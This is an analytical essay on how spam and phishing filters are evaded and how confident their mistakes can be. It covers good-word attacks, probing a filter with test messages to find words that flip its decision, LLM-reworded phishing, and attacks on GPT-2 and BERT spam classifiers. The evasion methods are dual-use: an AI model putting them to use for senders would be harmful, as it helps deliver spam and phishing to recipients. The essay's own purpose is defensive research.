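The most common words in English lowered the score only slowly. A spammer would need between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the word list.

Words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam worked much better. Lowd and Meek took their ordinary English from 1987 Reuters articles, samples of written and spoken British English, and 1992 posts on Usenet, an early system of discussion groups. They compared word frequencies in these sources with those in a public archive of recent spam. Naive Bayes computes weights in much the same way, so the spammer is building a rough copy of the filter from public data. With the best source, adding 112 words would get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 would do the same for logistic regression.

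Those two figures slightly overstate how well a spammer guessing blind would do, because they come from different word lists and the spammer wouldn't know which to use. The Reuters list was the best against naive Bayes but the worst against logistic regression, where it would take 735 words. The Usenet list was the best against logistic regression but the worst against naive Bayes, where it would take 257 words.

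### Using the filter to find the words

A spammer with an account on the service can send test messages to that account and see which ones the filter blocks. Graham-Cumming did this with random groups of words, but if the filter blocks every copy, the spammer learns almost nothing.

Lowd and Meek avoided the problem by testing words on a message close to the filter's threshold. Their program takes one message that the filter delivers and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter's decision changes. The last two versions differ by one word, and both are usually very close to the threshold. The program then adds dictionary words to the blocked version, one at a time, and counts a word as good if the filter now delivers the message.

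To find the strongest good words, the program tests them against spam words. It adds one good word and one spam word to a message that the filter barely blocks. If the filter delivers the result, the good word outweighs the spam word. The program repeats this test with different spam words to narrow the list of good words.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes: words to free half of blocked spam | Logistic regression: words to free half of blocked spam |
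|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes the score worse | Makes the score worse |
| Common in English, best source | 898 | 845 |
| Common in English and rare in spam, best source | 112 | 149 |
| Any good words found by testing | 59 (3,083 test messages) | 20 (4,262 test messages) |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29 (61,982 test messages) | 9 (68,987 test messages) |

Whether more than 60,000 test messages is too many depends on what the spammer gets for them. Lowd and Meek considered even 100,000 a reasonable price for a list that would get 10 million emails delivered, while 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. (They worked out the theory of such queries in *Adversarial Learning* (2005).)

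### Accuracy and resistance

Logistic regression was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but spam needed only nine added words to get past it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. Even the quick search for words to add was more effective against logistic regression than the thorough search was against naive Bayes.

The difference between logistic regression and naive Bayes came from their most extreme negative weights. Their average negative weights were nearly the same, at −0.023 and −0.024 respectively. But the most innocent feature in logistic regression had a weight of −0.63, which alone supplied almost two thirds of the score reduction needed to get the median blocked message past the filter, compared with 13% for the most innocent feature in naive Bayes.

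Logistic regression can keep raising a word's weight as long as this helps it label the training messages correctly, so a word that decides many borderline cases can end up with a very large weight. This is useful on ordinary mail, but a spammer who finds such a word and adds it to a message shifts that message's score toward legitimate by the same amount.

Lowd and Meek also added words to actual spam from the test set, up to 100 per message. With words from the quick search, naive Bayes let through 62.5% of the spam it had previously blocked, and logistic regression let through 99.8%. (Retraining on attacked messages restored both filters.)

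The result does not fully hold for spammers who have to guess which words to add. Three of the four word sources in the Hotmail experiment were less effective against logistic regression than against naive Bayes. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) found the same pattern in a different collection of messages in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*. They sorted 36,674 messages by date into eleven batches, trained on each batch and tested on the next. They added up to 500 words to half of the spam in each test batch, drawing them at random from a list of 1,000 words that were much more frequent in legitimate mail than in spam.

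Jorgensen and colleagues set the threshold so that 90% of the messages each filter called spam were spam. At that setting, logistic regression caught 98.6% of spam before the attack and 56.7% when the attacked messages had 500 extra words. Naive Bayes fell from 98.4% to 50.0%, about what a filter would catch if every attacked message got through. Only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 features the filters used, so the spammer mostly missed the words the filters weighted heavily. When the researchers gave the spammer the exact feature list and added every good word on it to all the spam, each filter caught less than 6% of it.

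Large weights are therefore dangerous mainly when an opponent can find them, and the obvious remedy is to keep them small. Logistic regression usually includes *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights. Lowd and Meek used a penalty equivalent to Σᵢ λᵢ² / (2σ²), where the λᵢ are the weights. A smaller σ² makes the penalty heavier and spreads the evidence over more words. They chose σ² = 0.1 because it did best on held-out mail.

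With σ² = 0.01, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words. For the strongest attack, that would be roughly 14 to 18 words instead of nine, still far fewer than the 29 for naive Bayes. The number of test messages also rose, by at most threefold. Lowd and Meek thought even smaller values might make the filter more robust but would reduce its accuracy when nobody was attacking, though they didn't publish the size of that loss.

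Adding legitimate-looking words may have little effect at first. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) compares several classifiers on a public collection of 75,419 emails. They all performed about equally well without an attack, but under attack, those that spread their weights more evenly across words held up better because the attacker had to change more words.

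A filter that is completely immune to added good words misses much more spam. Jorgensen and colleagues trained a logistic regression filter only on words that indicate spam, so good words had no effect on it, but it never caught more than 72.3% of spam. Filters need good words to recognise legitimate mail that happens to contain suspicious ones, and spammers can add those same good words to their messages.

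Their own compromise was a filter that divided each message's words into suspicious, neutral and innocent groups and treated the message as spam if any group looked like spam. It caught 96.3% of spam before the attack, about two percentage points less than ordinary logistic regression, and still caught 92.7% with 500 added words. Against the spammer who knew the feature list, it caught 74.3%.

### From simulated attacks to real mail

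These were all simulations, and the Hotmail results need particular care. Most of the word counts are extrapolated from average weights, and a few exceed the number of words in the list they came from. The filter also stayed fixed while the program sent it tens of thousands of messages, but a real provider might update the filter or close the account.

The labels were also noisy. Users made mistakes, disagreed about what spam is, and may sometimes have mislabelled mail on purpose. Lowd and Meek therefore considered the raw error rates meaningless, so nobody can convert "half of blocked spam" into a share of all spam delivered. Most people would not accept a filter that blocked 10% of their legitimate mail, though part of that figure was labelling error. A stricter limit would probably not have protected the filters. Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5% and found them more vulnerable, perhaps because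 with a higher threshold, the score of blocked spam doesn't have to drop as far to get through.

Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, examined 984 spam emails from 2003 to 2018 and found hidden added passages in 214. They chose the sample to cover different years, message lengths and amounts of hidden text, so the proportion doesn't show how common the trick was. One email from July 2007 showed the recipient three short lines and a link. It also contained well over a hundred words in white type about Java programming and software design, apparently taken from a description of a textbook. A filter can't catch such passages just by looking for lists of unrelated words, because they come from real prose. Lowd and Meek had foreseen this weakness. Betts and colleagues could not tell which of the emails had got past a filter.

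Filters built on language models don't add up one weight per word, so the arithmetic above does not apply to them directly. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained two small, older models, GPT-2 and BERT, to recognise spam. They then added to spam messages 11 words that had fooled a conventional classifier trained on the Enron mail, such as "kaminski" and "enrononline". Both models missed all the spam when the words came at the start of a message, 27% to 38% when they came after the first sentence, and 1% to 5% when they came at the end, which is close to the rate without an attack.

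Tang and Li attribute the pattern to the way language models use earlier text to interpret what follows. A simpler explanation is that the experiment used only the first 32 tokens of each message. These models split rare names into several tokens, so the 11 words probably filled most of that space, leaving little of the spam to classify. In a longer message, words added at the end would have been cut off. The experiment shows a serious weakness in filters that process only the beginning of a message, but it doesn't show whether added words would outweigh the spam in a model that processes the whole message.

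## Spam reworded by language models

A spammer can use a language model to make the same offer without a suspicious word, rather than disguising the word or outweighing it. If a rewrite of "Sorry, madam: very valuable promotion" keeps only "sorry" and "very", those two words contribute −4.17 under Graham's weights, and the new words would have to add 6.36 to reach his threshold. No token can add more than 4.6, so one new spam word would not be enough.

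A reworded message contains only ordinary words in an ordinary order, so it lacks the traces that disguises leave, such as odd spellings, invisible characters or a block of white text. A language model can also write every copy afresh, which removes the repetition that near-duplicate detection relied on against image spam. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) describes the same problem with attachments, whose hashes are often unique even when the files do the same thing, so a list of known bad files catches less.

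A reworded message still has to ask for something and come from somewhere, so a filter can keep using the request and the origin as evidence. It can also use the link, which is usually but not always present. According to Help Net Security, 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025 were "conversational", meaning they simply prompted the recipient to reply or carry out a routine business task.

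Fluent text need not lower the response rate the way visible disguises do. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a test on human subjects in which 54% clicked the link in personalised emails that a language model wrote automatically. Emails by human experts did equally well, while generic scam emails from online databases had a click rate of 12%. Personalisation may explain more of that gap than fluency does.

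### How much malicious email language models write

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement. The team, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, ran three detectors of machine-written text on hundreds of thousands of unwanted emails that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can be certain who wrote a given email, but people almost certainly wrote those sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so any that a detector flags from that period count as errors. The team also tested the detectors on emails it had generated itself.

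By April 2025, at least 51% of spam was machine-written, according to the most precise detector. The share was about 14% for business email compromise, in which the sender typically asks a senior employee for a payment.

The detector's two error rates determine how to interpret such a figure. Let q be the share of emails it flags, f the share of human-written emails it flags wrongly, and t the share of machine-written emails it flags correctly. The true machine-written share is then

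p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a detector flags 51% of a month's spam as machine-written. If it flags 1% of human-written spam and 80% of machine-written spam, the true machine-written share is 63%. If it flags 5% of human-written spam and all machine-written spam, the true share is 48%. A detector that rarely flags human writing but misses some machine writing therefore gives an underestimate, which is why the team could present 51% as a minimum.

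The weak point is f, which comes from mail sent in 2022. The detector is itself a classifier subject to distribution shift, so f may have risen if people who write their own spam have changed their style since then, perhaps by copying machine-written templates. The 2022 mail can't be used to check this.

The title of Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) goes further than its data. They cover only mail the company had already detected, sent mostly to people in countries where English is widely spoken. If machine-written spam gets past filters more often than other spam, it makes up a larger share of all spam than of detected spam. *SoK* (2025), a survey of phishing written by language models, quotes a figure of 82% from the security company KnowBe4. The 51% figure is easier to assess because Hao's team measured its detectors' errors on mail older than ChatGPT.

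Most senders seem to use language models to edit their emails. Barracuda found that machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but were equally urgent. Some were reworded variants of a single message, which led the company to suspect that senders were testing which wording got past filters and drew clicks. In a statement from Columbia Engineering, Hao said that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails, not changing their strategies. He added that this makes spam harder to detect, which may be true but can't be established using only emails that a filter caught.

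### Experiments with reworded messages

*AURA* (Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun, 2026) presents a filter that checks a message's links first and passes uncertain cases to a small language model. For comparison, the paper cites losses of 8 to 9 F1 points for Gmail's filter and SpamAssassin on reworded phishing. *F1* combines *precision*, the share of flagged messages that are phishing, with *recall*, the share of phishing that the filter catches.

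The figures come from *Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the subjects and bodies of 600 emails from the Nazario collection, a public archive of phishing, once from an instruction alone and once with three example rewrites added. Both versions were meant to get past filters. The researchers left 600 legitimate emails unchanged, so only the phishing shifted.

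| Filter | Original phishing missed | Missed after simple rewording | Missed after rewording with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 1.8% | 6.8% | 19.5% |
| Proofpoint (a commercial filter) | 1.3% | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| SpamAssassin | 4.0% | 9.2% | 22.5% |
| Logistic regression | 5.2% | 14.2% | 23.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 5.5% | 13.7% | 30.3% |

Rewording with examples lowered the published F1 scores of Gmail and SpamAssassin by about 8 points each. The real losses were probably larger. The published counts add up to 600 phishing and 600 legitimate emails only if the columns for correctly classified phishing and correctly classified legitimate mail were swapped. Correcting the swap gives losses of about 10 and 11 points.

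The examples made little difference in a second collection, of 400 emails offering large sums of money. Gmail missed 4 originals, 49 simple rewrites and 51 rewrites made with examples.

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword spam that SpamAssassin had already caught, then ran it through the filter again. When the messages kept their original headers, apart from new dates and anonymised addresses, 9.4% of the rewrites got through (107 of 1,135). When the researchers removed all but a few basic headers, 73.7% did (101 of 137). Swapping suspicious words for milder ones from a fixed list got at most 0.4% through. Rewording with GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about 0.17 cents per email.

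The 73.7% needs some care because removing the headers had already badly weakened the filter, which caught only 189 of 2,091 messages before any rewording. The filter recognized those 189 from their text alone, so they were also the messages that rewording was most likely to get past it. Josten and Weis also report that 95.8% of the spam with few headers was classified as legitimate, but 1,902 of those 2,003 messages had passed the filter without rewording. They note that the spam was almost 20 years old, which may have affected the results.

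The most alarming figures for commercial services come from Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*. Of 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o, Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%. Yahoo blocked 90%, but it also flagged 58% to 66% of legitimate machine-written mail. Without results for human-written phishing sent in the same way, it is unclear how much AI authorship affected these rates. In the test by Afane and colleagues, Gmail caught about 80% of even the hardest rewrites. One possible reason is that those rewrites were based on a well-known public archive, and Gmail may have already processed emails with the same links and requests.

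### When only the author changes

Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) found in *CyberCane* that machine authorship made almost no difference to most methods. They used DataPhish 2025, a collection of 3,075 original emails, each in four versions, one written by a person and three by language models. They trained each method on human-written emails and set its threshold to flag at most 1% of legitimate mail. They then tested it on machine-written versions of other emails, with human-written versions as a control. Legitimate mail came from the same distribution throughout.

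| Method | Human-written phishing caught | Machine-written phishing caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| CyberCane (similarity in meaning to known phishing) | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Similarity in wording to known phishing | 44.0% | 27.2% |

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Rewording hurt only one method, which compared the words of a new message with those of stored phishing emails. It caught 27.2% of the machine-written phishing. Rewording accounts for about 17 percentage points of its failure, and most of the rest was already present on the human-written control.

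Matching a new message against stored spam is fragile because rewording can leave few words in common. Suppose the stored message is "Verify your account now or lose access" and the new one is "Please confirm your account details to keep access". The messages have seven and eight words, and share three. Their cosine similarity, with each word counted once, is 3 / √(7 × 8), or 0.40, where identical messages score 1. A trained classifier can instead give weight to "confirm", "account" and "details" because those words appeared in other phishing emails it was trained on, and a rewrite that makes the same request tends to use similar words.

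Hakim and colleagues also kept all versions of an email together, in either the training set or the test set. In an ordinary random split of DataPhish, 96% of test emails had another version in the training set. An earlier form of their detector caught 99.7% of the phishing emails that had another version there and 82.1% of those that did not.

### Why the experiments disagree

Josten and Weis's results conflict because their filters had different features available. Rewording changes the text of spam but not its headers, so it does great harm to a filter that has only the text and little to one that still has informative headers.

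The clearest remaining difference between the study in which logistic regression suffered and the one in which it didn't is the purpose of the rewriting. The DataPhish versions are paraphrases, which keep many of the words that go with a request for a password. Afane and colleagues asked for text that would evade filters, and the rewriting replaced alarm words such as "urgent", which are among the most likely to trigger a filter, with the vocabulary of routine account notices. Features can't explain the different results, because both Afane and colleagues and Hakim and colleagues gave logistic regression word counts that put more weight on rarer words. Both also kept the legitimate mail the same, and the phishing overlapped. About two thirds of the DataPhish test phishing belonged to families with a near-copy in the Nazario collection.

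When Afane and colleagues trained their three simple classifiers on a set that included machine-written rewrites, accuracy on reworded phishing rose by 10 to 13 percentage points. The evasive rewrites therefore still differed from legitimate mail in ways that word counts could capture, and the original classifiers missed them because they had been trained on no examples. If versions of the same email appeared in both the training and test sets, though, part of the gain came only from recognizing emails the classifiers had already seen in another version.

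The *CyberCane* result supports only the narrow conclusion that fluent machine-written text is not in itself a problem for a trained classifier. It provides little evidence about how a classifier would handle a sender who rewrites messages to get past that particular filter. Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from padding messages with innocent text, they did not test attackers who adapt to their method.

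Real mail collected over several years might show whether rewording has hurt filters in practice. Berjawi and colleagues tested their filter on two archives covering 2015 to 2025, the Nazario phishing archive and an archive of general spam, neither of which they had used for training. The filter's F1 score was 98.6% on mail from the same sources as its training data, 95.0% on the Nazario archive and 94.4% on the general spam. On the Nazario archive, the score fell from 95.7% for 2021 to 93.9% for 2022 and 92.5% for 2025. They suggest that machine-written messages contributed to the decline.

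The dates fit that explanation poorly. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so it can explain little of that year's drop, the largest in the series. In the general spam archive, the filter's worst year was 2019, at 91.2%, and 2022 was one of its better years, at 94.9%. The researchers didn't check who had written any of the messages. Their training data also included thousands of machine-written emails, which may have protected the filter from a larger decline. The filter still lost only a few points on a decade of mail from new sources, though all the legitimate messages in that test came from the old Enron archive.

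### When legitimate mail changes

All these comparisons used the same legitimate mail. Hakim and colleagues got their most striking result when they changed it. They trained classifiers on Nazario phishing and legitimate mail from 2002, and set each threshold to flag 1% of the old legitimate mail. On DataPhish, logistic regression on word counts flagged 22.9% of legitimate mail, and the version with embeddings flagged 20.2%. At those rates, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of the expected 100.

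The classifiers still caught at least 98% of the phishing and, in most cases, scored it higher than legitimate mail. The threshold failed, though it had worked for the old mail. New legitimate messages scored higher than old ones, so many of them exceeded it.

Three quarters of the DataPhish emails are machine-written, including the legitimate ones, so this experiment can't separate the effect of language models from that of a new source of mail. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the phishing fixed and switched the legitimate mail among three collections that all predate modern language models. In four of the six pairings, even the better of the two logistic regression classifiers flagged between 7.6% and 58.4% of legitimate mail. A change in legitimate mail alone can therefore cause the excess false positives, with no language model involved.

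The worst results came from thresholds set on Ling-Spam, the archive of a single academic mailing list. With these thresholds, the two classifiers flagged 71.7% and 93.6% of the legitimate mail in DataPhish. Scholarly discussion probably looks much less like phishing than an ordinary account notice does. When thresholds were set on DataPhish and applied to the older collections, no method exceeded the 1% limit on average.

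*CyberCane* is an attempt to reduce this dependence. It removes personal details from a message, computes an embedding and finds the most similar phishing emails in its store. If σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are the three highest similarities, the main part of the score is

n = 0.65σ₁ + 0.35 × (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃) / 3

Simple rules, such as those for suspicious links or password requests, can raise the score but not lower it. Legitimate mail affects only the threshold. With the 2002 mail as its reference, CyberCane flagged 5.4% of legitimate DataPhish mail, about a quarter of what the trained classifiers flagged but still five times the limit. It also caught less phishing, 86.4%. With Ling-Spam as the reference, it flagged 26.9% of the legitimate mail, so the design only partly solves the problem.

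The embedding also made the filter vulnerable to good words again, because it describes the message as a whole. Adding an equal length of legitimate text to each phishing email cut the share caught from 86.4% to 51.7%. The researchers then scored sections of about 500 characters separately and used the highest score. That version caught 82.0% of unpadded phishing and 71.7% of padded phishing, and it flagged only 2.7% of legitimate mail.

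Hakim and colleagues recommend trained classifiers for organisations that have labelled legitimate mail of their own. When training and test mail came from the same collection, these classifiers flagged between 0.8% and 1.6% of legitimate mail as spam.

### Language models as filters

A language model can also judge a message directly, without training on mail from the organisation that uses it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of phishing emails with no false positives. According to the study's 2024 version, the test had 363 phishing emails but only 18 legitimate ones, so the lack of false positives is weak evidence. A filter that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 18 right. The 2024 version also found that models did much better when asked whether an email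 was suspicious than when asked about its intention.

Results from larger tests are more mixed. On DataPhish, Hakim and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, caught 83.7% of phishing while flagging 0.2% of legitimate mail. This was better than CyberCane's result, but Llama took 4.6 seconds per email, compared with about 0.2 seconds for CyberCane. Another open model, gpt-oss-120b, stayed under the 1% limit with a threshold set on the 2002 mail, but caught only 56.4% of phishing.

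Evasive rewording also affects filters that use language models. Afane and colleagues found that, of the 400 money-offer emails, GPT-4 missed one in its original form, 28 after a simple rewrite and 35 after a rewrite made with examples. Gemini 1.5 missed 14, 76 and 89, respectively. Both models are now old. Hidden text can also mislead language-model filters.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) tested newer mail and one newer model. Its PhishFuzzer collection starts from 3,000 emails in public archives and 300 that people donated from private and company inboxes. A language model wrote six variants of each, making 23,100 emails with the originals, divided equally among phishing, spam and legitimate mail. Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro then sorted the emails into the three classes.

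Qwen was clearly less accurate on the private emails, which the researchers describe as unseen mail from 2026, than on the public ones. Gemini did about equally well on both. The researchers see this as a strong sign of *contamination*, meaning that Qwen's training data included the public emails and the model had partly memorized the answers. That is plausible, since the archives have been online for years, but the researchers didn't test it directly. The private emails, some of which came from companies' phishing-awareness exercises, may just be harder. Gemini's similar accuracy on both groups doesn't rule that out, because a stronger model could do well on both, and it doesn't prove that Gemini's training data excluded the public emails.

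Given only the subject and body, Qwen classified 1,190 of the 7,700 phishing emails as legitimate, while Gemini did so with 33. Gemini was also more suspicious of legitimate mail and called 398 messages phishing, compared with 29 for Qwen. (How far to trust the confidence such models state is a separate matter.)

Both models did badly on ordinary spam. Qwen recognised 25% of it and Gemini 29%, and they classified most of the rest as legitimate. Adding the sender, links and attachment names improved their detection of phishing but lowered their detection of spam to 19% and 25%. The way Toth and colleagues built the collection probably contributed to this. A language model had filled in many of the missing links, and its instructions allowed real company domains for spam and legitimate mail but only invented or look-alike domains for phishing. The extra information therefore helped to identify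 phishing but made spam look more like legitimate mail.

The weakness on spam stems more from missing information about the recipient than from the choice of model. A careful reader can often find signs of deception in a phishing message, but whether a message is spam can depend on who receives it. The same conference invitation may be a nuisance to one person and welcome to another who signed up for it. A mail provider can check whether someone has answered, ignored or reported earlier messages from a sender, but the two models had only the message.

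## Why a filter can be confident and wrong

A filter's stated confidence matters because people act on it. A provider might deliver a message without further checks if its spam probability is 5%, but look again if it is 50%. *Distributional shift*, by Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues, claimed that filters may miss spam that has changed, and that they are often highly confident when they do. There is now plenty of evidence for the first claim. The second needs separate evidence, since a filter could also miss a message by a narrow margin.

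### What it means for confidence to be right

A filter is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the messages it calls legitimate with 95% confidence, 95% should be legitimate. To check this, researchers sort messages into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct decisions. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

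ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where group m contains nₘ of the N messages.

Suppose a filter labels 1,000 messages legitimate with 95% confidence, and 950 of them are, so its confidence matches its accuracy. Spammers then find a disguise that gets another 200 spam messages the same label with the same confidence. The filter hasn't changed, but it is now right about only 950 of 1,200 messages, or 79%, which is 16 percentage points below its confidence.

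The filter's average confidence in its mistakes is 95% both before and after the disguise. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) defines overconfidence as this average, which seems to be what the claim about spam filters refers to. But even a perfectly calibrated filter is wrong about 5% of the messages it classifies with 95% confidence. The disguise does harm by making such mistakes much more common than the stated confidence implies.

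Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier that predicts the overall average for every input has no calibration error, even though its predictions don't help the user tell one input from another. Researchers therefore often also report the *Brier score*, which for a spam filter is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of spam and the truth (1 for spam, 0 for legitimate mail). A spam message scored at 5% adds about 0.90 to the sum being averaged, while one scored at 50% adds 0.25.

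Calibration error averaged over all mail can also hide a small spam campaign. If 1% of messages are disguised spam that the filter rates as 5% likely to be spam, and the filter is perfectly calibrated on the rest, the error is still below 0.01.

### Related words counted as separate evidence

Naive Bayes multiplies the odds from each word. Ten words that each favour legitimate mail 3 to 1 give odds of 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, a confidence of 99.998%. That is correct if the words occur independently within each class. If all ten come from the same standard footer and always appear together, they are only one piece of evidence, and the correct odds are 3 to 1, or 75%.

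Graham gave an example of this without presenting it as a problem. In his mail, "sex" indicated a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" one of 0.99, and he combined them into 0.9997. The formula multiplies odds of about 32 to 1 by odds of 99 to 1. But a message that contains one of these words is presumably more likely to contain the other, so the second word adds less evidence than the formula assumes.

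The developers of SpamBayes started with Graham's formula and had the same trouble with HTML. Peters (2002), in *Introducing myself*, explained that every formatting tag had a high spam probability, although finding both a line-break tag and a paragraph tag in a message provides little more evidence than finding one of them. Counting each tag separately made legitimate HTML mail look like spam. The team removed most tags before scoring, which also removed the evidence that a later spam message hid text in white type.

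SpamBayes' *Background Reading* reports that under Graham's formula, most spam scored near 100 and most legitimate mail near 0, but a significant number of legitimate messages scored near 100 and some spam scored near 0. Very few messages scored in between. The developers saw this in ordinary testing, so a filter can make confident mistakes even when nobody has changed the mail to deceive it.

Graham also published the fifteen words that decided the score of a spam message his filter missed. They included "perl", "python", "tcl" and "scripting", all common in a programmer's mail, as well as his own first name and surname. His formula gives the message a spam probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or odds of two quadrillion to one that it was legitimate. If the four programming terms counted as one clue and the two parts of his name as another, the odds would still be about 60 million to one. Counting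 related words as separate clues inflated the odds, but the message would have got through anyway because it resembled Graham's mail.

Logistic regression is less prone to double counting, but it can still be confidently wrong about a message whose most informative words were not in its training data.

### When the spam words no longer count

A filter has no evidence about an unfamiliar token, so it has to assume something. Graham's default of 0.4 is a weak vote for legitimate mail, and it rarely makes the top fifteen. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, proposed a formula that treats rare and unseen words in the same way:

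f(w) = (s × x + n × p(w)) / (s + n)

Here p(w) is the spam probability calculated from past mail, n is the number of messages that contained the word, x is the assumed probability for a new word, and s is the strength given to that assumption. With Robinson's suggested starting values, s = 1 and x = 0.5, a word seen only once, in a spam message, gets 0.75 instead of 1. An unseen word gets 0.5, which counts neither for nor against spam.

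Giving zero weight to an unknown word is reasonable but risky, because the filter then classifies the message as if it contained only the remaining words. Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and a message contains three spam words that together add 7 to the log-odds of spam, along with ordinary words that subtract 3. The spam words alone would give a spam probability of 99.9%.

| Version of the message | Spam words | Ordinary words | Total | Probability of spam |
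|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +7 | −3 | +4 | 98.2% |
| Spam words disguised | 0 | −3 | −3 | 4.7% |
| Disguised, with twice the ordinary evidence | 0 | −6 | −6 | 0.2% |

After the disguise, the filter assigns 95% probability to the wrong answer because it has lost most of the evidence for the right one. Its output doesn't show that this evidence is missing. The error can occur without double counting, even if every remaining weight accurately summarizes past mail.

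The loss is one-sided because the sender chose which words to disguise. If transmission errors had instead garbled half the evidence on each side, the total would be +3.5 − 1.5 = +2, and the filter would still call the message spam, with 88% confidence. Random damage pulls the score toward zero, so confidence tends to fall as information disappears. A spammer removes only the evidence of spam, so the score passes zero and becomes negative, and the filter grows more confident that the message is legitimate.

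### A score compares two classes

The calculation can't detect the loss because it only compares spam with legitimate mail. Suppose a typical message of a certain length has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ under the filter's model of its own class. A new message of that length has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ under the model of spam and 10⁻⁵⁷ under the model of legitimate mail. It is very unlike both, but the second figure is 1,000 times the first, so with equal priors the filter assigns a 99.9% probability to the message being legitimate. The derivation of the naive Bayes score divides one class's posterior probability by the other's, which removes P(x), the term that would have shown how unusual the message was.

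*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about classifiers in general. A program trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. Its training never required it to learn what distinguishes either animal from everything else.

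The last row of the table shows a related problem with linear scores. Twice as much ordinary evidence gives twice the score, and ten times as much would give −30. Nothing in the formula pulls the score back toward zero when a message goes beyond anything in the training mail. If the filter counts repetitions, a sender can lower the score as far as the message length allows.

Tim Peters, a SpamBayes developer, tested how Graham's formula scores evidence that belongs to neither class. In a mailing-list exchange with Robinson (2002), he described generating 5,000 sets of fifty random word probabilities, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Graham's formula scored 2,051 of the sets below 0.05 and 2,081 above 0.95, so 83% of the random sets received a near-certain score.

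This happens because the log-odds of a random probability of this kind have a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the sum of fifty has a standard deviation of about 1.8 × √50, or 12.8. The combined probability falls below 0.05 or rises above 0.95 once the sum is only 2.94 away from zero in either direction. Chance alone therefore produces near certainty more often as the filter adds up more words.

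Hakim and colleagues provide evidence that comparing a message with both legitimate mail and phishing can itself cause errors. With the 1% thresholds they had set on old mail, a method that subtracted a message's similarity to legitimate mail from its similarity to phishing flagged 22.5% of newer legitimate mail. A method that used the same embeddings but measured only similarity to phishing flagged 6.0%. With word counts, the two-class method (logistic regression) flagged 22.9% and the phishing-only method flagged 4.5%. A two-class method could flag new legitimate mail that didn't look much like phishing, because that mail no longer looked like the old legitimate mail.

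### Keeping separate scores for spam and legitimate mail

Robinson's first alternative to Graham's formula had the opposite fault. In Peters's random test, it gave every set of clues a score between 0.35 and 0.65, but when Peters added fifty clues of 0.99 to each set, the average score rose only to 0.70. SpamBayes needed a rule that gave random clues a score near the middle and strong evidence a score near 0 or 1.

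The rule it adopted, also based on a proposal by Robinson, uses a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for combining probabilities. If n probabilities fᵢ are random and evenly spread between 0 and 1, then −2 Σ ln fᵢ follows a known distribution, the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Let Q(v) be the chance that a value from this distribution exceeds v. SpamBayes calculates

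S = 1 − Q(−2 Σᵢ ln(1 − fᵢ))

H = 1 − Q(−2 Σᵢ ln fᵢ)

score = (1 + S − H) / 2

S is high when the evidence for spam is stronger than random clues would usually produce, and H is the equivalent for legitimate mail. For typical spam, S is high and H is low, so the score is near 1. If a message has strong evidence on both sides, S and H are both high, and if it has little evidence on either side, both are low. In both cases the score is near 0.5, and SpamBayes labels the message "unsure".

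The table below compares the formulas on real mail, using the fifteen word probabilities that Graham published for two of his spam messages. The other rows are invented. The last two leave out the disguised words and split the −3 from the disguised message in different ways. SpamBayes' default "unsure" range is 0.20 to 0.90.

| Evidence | Graham's formula | SpamBayes formula | SpamBayes answer |
|---|---|---|---|
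| Eight clues of 0.99 and seven of 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Unsure |
| The "valuable promotion" spam that Graham's filter barely caught | 0.90 | 0.52 | Unsure |
| Disguised spam, six ordinary words at −0.5 each | 0.05 | 0.27 | Unsure |
| Disguised spam, three ordinary words at −1 each | 0.05 | 0.16 | Legitimate |
| The spam full of programming terms that Graham's filter missed | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.06 | Legitimate |

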